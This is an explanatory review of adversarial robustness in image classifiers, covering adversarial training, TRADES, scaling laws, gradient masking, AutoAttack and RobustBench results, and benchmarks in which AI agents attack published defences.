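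Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured training compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to get the output and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the weights. A PGD step takes about two, because it needs only the gradient for the pixels. Adding ten PGD steps to an ordinary training step brings the total to 23, nearly eight times the compute of the ordinary step alone. A variant called TRADES, described below, takes 27, or nine times as much.

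Fast adversarial training needs less computation than the standard method. According to the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it uses a single-step attack, and some methods start the attack from the perturbation found for the previous batch or in the previous pass through the data. The RobustBench leaderboard marks three of its CIFAR-10 entries as fast methods. Their tested robust accuracy is between 43.2 and 44.8 percent, about the same as the 44.0 percent of Mądry and colleagues' network.

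### What one step does to a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network's answer changes from one class to another. In the following example, the image (0.3, 0.05) has only two values, measured from mid-grey. The margin is their weighted sum, with weights 1 and 5. The attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, so the allowed set is a square around the image.

The clean margin is 1 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.55. The attacker lowers both values by 0.1, giving (0.2, −0.05) and a margin of −0.05. The boundary cuts off one corner of the square, and the attacked image is in that corner.

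Suppose the loss is zero when the margin is at least 0.5, and 0.5 minus the margin otherwise. Ordinary training then leaves the weights unchanged, because the clean image has a loss of zero. Adversarial training computes the loss at the attacked image, (0.2, −0.05), where it is 0.55. With a learning rate of 2, the update adds twice the attacked image to the weights, which become 1.4 and 4.9.

| | Before the step | After the step |
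|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 5 | 1.4 and 4.9 |
| Clean margin | 0.55 | 0.665 |
| Worst margin within the budget | −0.05 | 0.035 |

The boundary has tilted and no longer crosses the square. The update raised the weight on the first value, which stays positive under attack, and lowered the weight on the second, whose sign the attacker can reverse.

With thousands of training images, the boundary has to avoid thousands of such squares, so it is more complicated than one that only separates the images and takes a larger network to represent. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave every digit the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

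After adversarial training, their robust MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each of which just rescaled the image. The ReLU that followed set every value below a threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels disappeared. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### The first strong results

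Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their PGD training used seven steps per image, though ten later became usual.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one gradient step | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On single-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
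| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 3.5 to 45.8 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Training on single-step attacks gave no protection against PGD, because the network learned to recognise only the narrow range of perturbations that a single step produces. Size helped here too, since a narrower network with PGD training reached only 79.4 percent on clean images and 43.7 percent under attack.

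Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". RobustBench lists a tested robust accuracy of 44.0 percent for their network. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues got a similar figure with plain PGD training. Their baseline, a ResNet-18, had a clean accuracy of 85.0 percent and a tested robust accuracy of 44.3 percent under AutoAttack. Adding a small module that rescales the values inside the network raised the robust accuracy to 47.3 percent. Other changes to the training method have achieved more. For the network design that Mądry and colleagues used, RobustBench lists tested robust accuracies of up to about 58 percent without extra data.

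### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only attacked images, so it doesn't distinguish an image that the network already gets wrong from one that it gets right until someone attacks it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. In the earlier example of 100 test images, the natural error is 10 percent. If the attacks found every vulnerable image, the boundary error is 40 percent, so the robust error is 50 percent.

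Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss. With p(x) for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, it minimises the average of

L(p(x), y) + β · maximum over allowed δ of L(p(x), p(x + δ))

The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The right-hand term penalises any change in the network's output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct, and β sets the weight of this term. Training still uses PGD as the attack, but PGD now maximises the difference from the clean output instead of the loss for the true label. It has to start from slightly noisy images, because at the clean image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The right-hand term doesn't involve the label, so it can also use unlabelled images.

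The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| β | Clean accuracy | Tested robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Further increases gain less and less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 raises robust accuracy by about 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4, while going from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.1 to 95.7 percent over the same range, and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

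On the larger network design that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES with β set to 6 reached 84.9 percent accuracy on clean images and 56.6 percent under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3 and 47.0 percent for their method. AutoAttack later lowered the robust figures to 53.1 and 44.0 percent, but TRADES remained more robust. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines how tests can overestimate the robustness of TRADES networks by larger margins than this.

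### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In all of these CIFAR-10 experiments, more robustness came with lower clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that this tradeoff may come from the data rather than the training method. They prove this for an artificial dataset with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

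When d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the same classifier is then almost always wrong. A change of 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

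The theorem covers every possible classifier. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy errs on only 1 percent of inputs. The strong feature points to the wrong class in 5 percent of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features instead on at least four fifths of those. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like one of those misleading inputs from the other class. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. It is therefore right on at most one fifth of the inputs whose strong feature is correct, which make up 95 percent of the total, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 percent. For a classifier with 96 percent clean accuracy, the limit is 76 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95 percent clean accuracy and 95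 percent robust accuracy.

More data would not remove this conflict, because the proof holds for a training set of any size. The researchers' experiments on real images are consistent with this result. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

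Zhang, Xing and colleagues give another artificial example, in which the two classes alternate in stripes as wide as the budget. A perfect classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100 percent. This is weaker evidence for a conflict between accuracy and robustness, because an allowed change can move an input into the neighbouring stripe, where the correct label is different. The result is then not an adversarial example by the definition used here.

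Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image datasets do not have this structure. The smallest l-infinity distance they found between two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget. If images of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands every change smaller than r. It gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. A change smaller than r leaves the input within r of its own class and more than r from every other. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap because the bell curves of its two classes overlap.

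This proves that a good classifier exists but doesn't show how to find it, since building the one in the proof requires knowing every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the gap between theory and practice. The most robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed this difference for TRADES and improved both clean and robust test accuracy.

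Tsipras and colleagues' result that accuracy and robustness can conflict is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result that the images in CIFAR-10 do not make this conflict unavoidable. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds that, for the models it analyses, the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features. The practical problem is then to replace those features with robust ones that carry as much information.

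### More data and larger networks

The best results on CIFAR-10 suggest that much of the lost accuracy is recoverable. RobustBench gives these figures for an l-infinity budget of 8/255, with the best known attack on each network:

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Tested robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
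| 2021 | With 100 million synthetic images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | With 50 million synthetic images from better generators | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | With 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 network is almost 30 points more robust than the 2017 one and 6.5 points more accurate on clean images. Its clean accuracy is slightly below that of the ordinary network on the same list, which has a clean accuracy of 94.8 percent and a robust accuracy of zero. In April 2026 the 2024 network still ranked first, with a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent. The second-ranked entry adds a filtering step to the same network. It scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10 percent.

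Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with ten PGD steps and mixed one real CIFAR-10 image with every seven synthetic ones. They chose the sizes of the network and the dataset with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs that predicts the result of a larger one. In its simplest form, for synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponent β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES. In the full version, B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so poorer images raise the loss that no amount of training can remove. The researchers fitted the formula to runs with networks of 6 to 316 million weights and datasets of 5 to 100 million images. It predicted the results for image generators that they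 had left out of the fit.

For a given amount of computation, the formula gives the best balance between network size (N) and dataset size (D), which should grow at roughly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the network should be about nine times larger and the dataset about eleven times larger. By this standard, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. A network of 79 million weights beat it by about one point with the same computation.

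The constant E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become, and it corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy, also about 90 percent by their estimate, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the fitted curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. It also assumes the same training method and type of network. The estimate is good evidence that scale alone would require an impractical amount of computation, but the exact limit is much less certain.

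### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100 percent would make sense if some attacks change what the picture shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

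By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28 percent of those that fooled the network and 7.3 percent of the whole test set. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's measured robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent.

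The researchers' estimate of human accuracy, 90.5 percent, comes from the same study. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody tested. It also averages three researchers' results on small, blurry pictures, and people mislabel some of the clean versions too. Its close match with the scaling law's limit may be partly luck. The finding that some attacked images are invalid is more secure because it relies on pictures that several people failed to recognise.

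The same finding weakens the argument of Yang and colleagues. They measured distances between the pictures in the dataset, but other possible pictures lie between those. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture labelled "horse" into one that people label as something else, then some pictures that people put in different classes are within the budget of each other. No classifier could score 100 percent on this test without disagreeing with people.

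### ImageNet and large vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) also studied scale on ImageNet in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, testing 36 vision models trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their threat model was much looser, with no limit on the size of the change and no use of information about the model. The changes included coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, random perturbations and added objects. The tests also included blur, fog-like corruptions and artistic renderings, which are closer to natural distribution shift than to an attack.

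The attack success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets, so these figures don't separate the two effects. Careful selection of the data seemed to matter more than its quantity. DINOv2-G, which learned from a curated collection of unlabeled images, had the lowest rate at 10.3 percent. Models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

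These rates are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures because none of the attacks searched for the worst perturbation of each image. A model that fails on 10 percent of the perturbations they produced could still fail on nearly every image under PGD.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a mixture of images, half of them overlaid with geometric patterns. The model became much better at classifying images with patterns of other shapes, but not images with patterns in new colours. People correctly labelled more than 93 percent of images overlaid with one of the most effective patterns, even at the highest opacity tested.

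## Why a robustness score is only an upper bound

The robust accuracies in the last section come from attacking a network and counting the images it still classifies correctly. This count can be too high but not too low. When an attack succeeds, anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget and misclassified, but when it fails, an adversarial example may still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender must show that no method does.

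For a given network, set of test images and threat model, this means that

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ tested robust accuracy

A valid proof guarantees that an image is safe, but some safe images may have no proof. A safe image survives every attack, but an unsafe image may also survive the attacks that were tried.

Suppose someone tests a network on ten images with three attacks. The network gets image 10 wrong even without an attack.

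| Image | One gradient step | PGD | Random search | Proof of safety | Actually safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | no | no |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | no | no |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | no | no |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | no | no |
| 6 | right | right | right | no | no |
| 7 | right | right | right | no | yes |
| 8 | right | right | right | yes | yes |
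| 9 | right | right | right | yes | yes |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no | no |

Tested robust accuracy is 70 percent with the single gradient step alone, 60 percent with random search and 50 percent with PGD. It is 40 percent with all three, because an image counts only if it survives every attack. Random search is weaker than PGD but still lowers the combined figure, because it breaks image 5, which the other two attacks miss. Certified accuracy is 20 percent and true robust accuracy is 30 percent. These tests cannot reveal that image 6 is unsafe and image 7 is safe.

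One network on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 has a tested robust accuracy of 32.64 percent and a certified accuracy of 32.24 percent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73 percent. The top-ranked network has a tested robust accuracy of 73.71 percent, but the list gives no certified figure for it, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below that.

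### Gradient masking

A network's accuracy under attack can greatly overstate its robustness when its gradients are a poor guide to the adversarial examples that exist. This problem, called gradient masking, can develop during training or result from the design of a defence. Athalye and colleagues call the designed kind obfuscated gradients and describe three forms, each with an attack that overcomes it.

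Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise a value from 0.54 to 0.57, which changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. To find such changes, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally but calculates the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is usually good enough.

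Random gradients occur when a defence alters each image at random, for example by resizing or shifting it. A gradient computed for one alteration may not be useful for the next. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many random alterations, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence processes an image in a long loop, using each output as the next input. The gradient is a product with one factor for each pass. Over fifty passes, factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and factors of 1.5 enlarge it about 600 million times. The loop often moves the image towards a particular set, such as images that resemble the training data. The attacker can search within that set directly without using the loop's gradient, because the loop doesn't change images that are already in the set.

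These are adaptive attacks, because the attacker designs them around a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a standard attack is failing because of masking:

- A single gradient step fools the network more often than many small steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the image entirely.
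- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not reveal every case, but researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because of masking. They were concerned mainly with defences that add random noise inside the network.

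### Defences that later attacks broke

Many published defences have failed under adaptive attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2020, a team led by Florian Tramèr broke thirteen defences, and in 2022, one led by Francesco Croce broke nine that adapt to each image at test time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives these counts and puts the total at over thirty peer-reviewed defences. It adds that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so the total probably leaves some out.

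Attackers may choose defences that look weak, so these counts don't show what share of all defences would fail. The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues is better evidence because it examined every defence accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0 and 9 percent when they tested each defence without added adversarial training. They broke the seventh partially, leaving 55 percent accuracy on MNIST.

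The other two defences used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its published claims. A variant of the method kept 15 percent accuracy at about half that budget.

A more recent case is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Kassis and colleagues broke this defence in 2025. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and purified each image only once, although the process is random. With correct gradients and enough random runs, the defence's robustness collapsed, even in versions that take a majority vote over several runs. A second team confirmed the result.

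### AI agents that break defences

Designing an adaptive attack usually takes an expert, but AI agents can now do some of this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much. It contains 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and 24 simplified versions written as exercises for students. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it alters the images so that the defence's accuracy falls to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

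In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21 percent of the published defences and 54 percent of the exercises. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the defences and 79 percent of the exercises. A group of agents together broke 37 percent of the defences and 87 percent of the exercises.

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 published defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. No model in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. When masking made a gradient misleading, the agent never found the right fix.

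Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the 2025 scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. In the March tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so developers could afford to have agents attack a defence before publishing it. An agent's failure to break a defence is not evidence that the defence is safe.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the usual test for image classifiers, was designed so that a result would not depend on how well a defence's own developers chose and tuned their attacks. It runs four attacks without manual tuning and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

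1. *APGD-CE* is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It maximises cross-entropy.
2. *APGD-DLR* does the same with a different loss, based on the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but it leaves this ratio unchanged.
3. *FAB* looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
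4. *Square Attack* makes random changes to square patches. It uses no gradients, so masking does not mislead it.

According to Talluri, the original AutoAttack study retested more than 50 defended networks and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, often by more than ten points. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

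*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* shows why the gradient-free part matters. Its researchers trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, using the TRADES method described earlier. With identical settings, some runs masked their gradients and others did not, depending only on the random starting point. The table compares one run of each kind:

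| Test | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD-CE | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| All of AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who tested only with PGD would choose the network with masking, because it looks better on both clean and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, it is only about half as robust as the other network. Square Attack lowers its accuracy much further than any gradient attack does, which is one of the warning signs above.

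The researchers counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. At their default settings, with β (the weight of the robustness term) at 3, seven of ten runs counted as masked. With β at 1, every run did at every batch size and learning rate tested. With β at 6, the value used for the well-known CIFAR-10 network, at most one run in ten did. That network's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, so masking is not a general objection to TRADES.

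The likely cause is the robustness term, which rewards a network for keeping its output the same under attack. The network can do this by making the loss so uneven that the attack gets stuck. In the masked run the researchers studied most closely, the network at times classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Some runs recovered without intervention. The researchers propose adding random noise to the training images whenever a measurement shows that PGD is failing to converge.

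Other tests suggest that the choice of attack matters in general. *AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that only a few clearly outperformed the rest. Some had bugs that stopped them from running properly. The paper recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, because a weak or faulty attack makes a defence look better than it is.

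### RobustBench and scores that later fell

RobustBench's rules exclude the designs most likely to make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks from outside researchers. The list has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack, another for accuracy under the best attack known, and a third for flagging results where AutoAttack may be unreliable.

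A network can satisfy these rules and still mask some of its gradients. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a filter to networks that had already been adversarially trained. For each channel in a layer, the filter replaces any value close to the channel's average over the training images with that average. This is meant to remove small variations that carry little information but that an attacker could use. The gradient is zero within the filtered range, so an attacker who relies on it cannot tell that a slightly larger change would get through.

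Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the filter masks gradients. In its defence, they reported that it also improved robustness to black-box attacks. They also designed an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the filter, which lowered robust accuracy only slightly. But RobustBench later recorded a more effective adaptive attack that combined APGD with BPDA. The table gives the results for three networks, with figures from the CIFAR-10 list and from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list:

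| Network | Best known without the filter | With the filter, AutoAttack | With the filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the filter seemed to improve robust accuracy by one to two points, but under the adaptive attack the filtered network did worse than the original. These scores therefore no longer give any reason to think that the filter helps. They don't prove that it is harmful either, because the original networks' scores are also upper bounds and might fall under better attacks.

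Accuracy fell further for two other CIFAR-10 entries. One network, whose final stage solves a differential equation, scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack. Its accuracy dropped to 64.20 percent when testers added adversarial examples made on the network it was built from, which fooled it on images where the direct attacks had failed. Another network keeps only the largest values in each layer, and its accuracy fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent, mainly because of 30 restarts of Square Attack. An adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same kind of layer to 0.16 percent.

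Of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 list, only these two and the two MeanSparse networks have since fallen more than one point below their AutoAttack results. AutoAttack therefore seems fairly reliable for plain adversarial training, but for most entries the list shows no stronger attack, which could mean either that none exists or that nobody has tried hard to find one. Talluri also cites an attack that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. That attack addresses a subtler form of masking, in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the search.

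### Networks trained on few-pixel attacks

The clearest example of an inflated score comes from networks trained to resist few-pixel attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. Their developers trained both with sparse PGD, the white-box few-pixel attack described earlier, and allowed it to change 120 pixels. One network had standard adversarial training and the other a version of TRADES. The tests let the attacker change 20 pixels, which is 2 percent of the image, and used 2,000 images. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

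| Attack | Standard training | TRADES version |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse PGD, stronger of two versions | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Sparse PGD, Sparse-RS and GRS combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

The first four attacks all use the gradient to decide which pixels to change, so they can all fail for the same reason. Their results would look convincing on their own, with the first network between 73 and 79 percent and the second between 80 and 86. But Sparse-RS, which ignores the gradient, brings the first network down to 35.2 percent. GRS, which checks each gradient-based change against the true loss, brings the TRADES version down to 58.0 percent.

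Sparse PGD fails badly only on the two networks trained against it. On another network of the same design, trained to resist small changes to every pixel, it left 9.4 percent accuracy, compared with 7.2 percent for Sparse-RS. On the two networks trained against Sparse PGD, the correlations between the gradient's predictions and the real effects of changing a pixel were −0.29 and −0.13, so the pixels that looked most useful to an attacker tended to be less useful than others. When the researchers altered GRS to accept every suggested change, it left the TRADES version with 87.2 percent accuracy instead of 58.0.

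Even the strongest single attack misses some adversarial examples. On the network with standard training, GRS broke 66 images that sparse PGD and Sparse-RS both missed, but those two attacks broke 58 that GRS missed. Combining all three lowers the tested accuracy to 31.9 percent, about three points below the lowest accuracy that any single attack reached.

The two networks still do much better in these tests than networks trained for other threat models. Nine networks trained to resist l-infinity or l2 attacks kept between 3 and 11 percent accuracy against the same combined attacks, again with 20 pixels. Training on few-pixel attacks may therefore have made the two networks more robust, but some of their advantage may also come from gradients that still hinder the search. The researchers leave open why GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the TRADES version, even though every measurement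 of individual pixel changes suggested that the gradient would not help.

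## Why training against attacks gives no guarantee

A network might be fully robust even though no attack could confirm it. Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to expect this from adversarial training. A small worst-case loss, they argued, is a guarantee "that no allowed attack will fool the network". That is correct as mathematics. Applying it to a network that someone has trained and put to use takes four premises:

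1. The attack used in training finds the worst perturbation of each image.
2. A low loss on the attacked images means that the network gives the right answer everywhere in each allowed set.
3. Robustness on the training images carries over to new images.
4. The attacker keeps to the budget used in training.

None of the four holds in general, though some fail by much more than others.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

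PGD moves uphill and stops at a local maximum, a point where no small step raises the loss further. Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel value by up to 0.1, and there are two classes, so a loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer. The loss is 0.4 on the clean image. Raising the value by 0.03 brings the loss to a peak of 0.6. Lowering it by 0.02 reduces the loss to 0.3, but lowering it further raises the loss again, to 0.9 at the edge of the allowed range. PGD finds the wrong answer only if it starts beyond the dip, as it does in two out of five random starts. Otherwise it stops at 0.6, and the image appears safe during training. With 3,072 values instead of one, the share of starting points that lead to the highest peak could be far smaller.

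Finding the true maximum is computationally hard. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents an exact method for checking ReLU networks, proves that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If we knew which ones output zero, the network would be linear and the worst perturbation would be easy to compute. But each ReLU that can switch on or off within the allowed set of perturbations may double the number of cases to check.

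*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) counted an average of 546 ReLUs per image that might switch on or off in one small, adversarially trained MNIST network. That allows up to 2⁵⁴⁶ combinations, or about 10¹⁶⁴, though a good solver can rule out most of them in bulk. NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of a problem, so it doesn't prove that PGD fails on any particular image, but it does mean that training has to rely on an approximate search, and the quality of that search can matter a lot.

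### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks can produce a network with no robustness at all. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, then tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
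|---|---|---|
| Step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |

With a random start and a moderate step, the method gives good results quickly. It took about 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7 percent. But you can't tell from clean accuracy which two of the four networks work.

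The failure is also sudden. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 during single-step training. Until about the 23rd pass through the data, the single-step attack was almost as strong as PGD, with the average loss under PGD at most 5 percent higher. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training images. In its experiments, too, accuracy under the single-step attack rose on both test and training images.

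A single gradient step finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed set. Single-step training lowers the loss only at the point where the step lands. The network can therefore learn a curved loss surface on which the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless perturbation, while other allowed perturbations still produce a high loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random nearby point and found that the two stopped matching just as robustness collapsed. The same failure occurred in a network with only one convolutional layer, where a single filter could cause it.

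Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler explanation. A random start shortens the average perturbation from 8/255 to about 7/255, and the gradient is more accurate over shorter distances. With early stopping, a step of 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.4 percent robust accuracy, compared with 45.6 percent for the random start. This also explains why random starts failed at a larger budget of 10/255, where robust accuracy collapsed to zero again. Adding a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned prevented the collapse. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain single-step training as a baseline to test whether newer methods avoid it.

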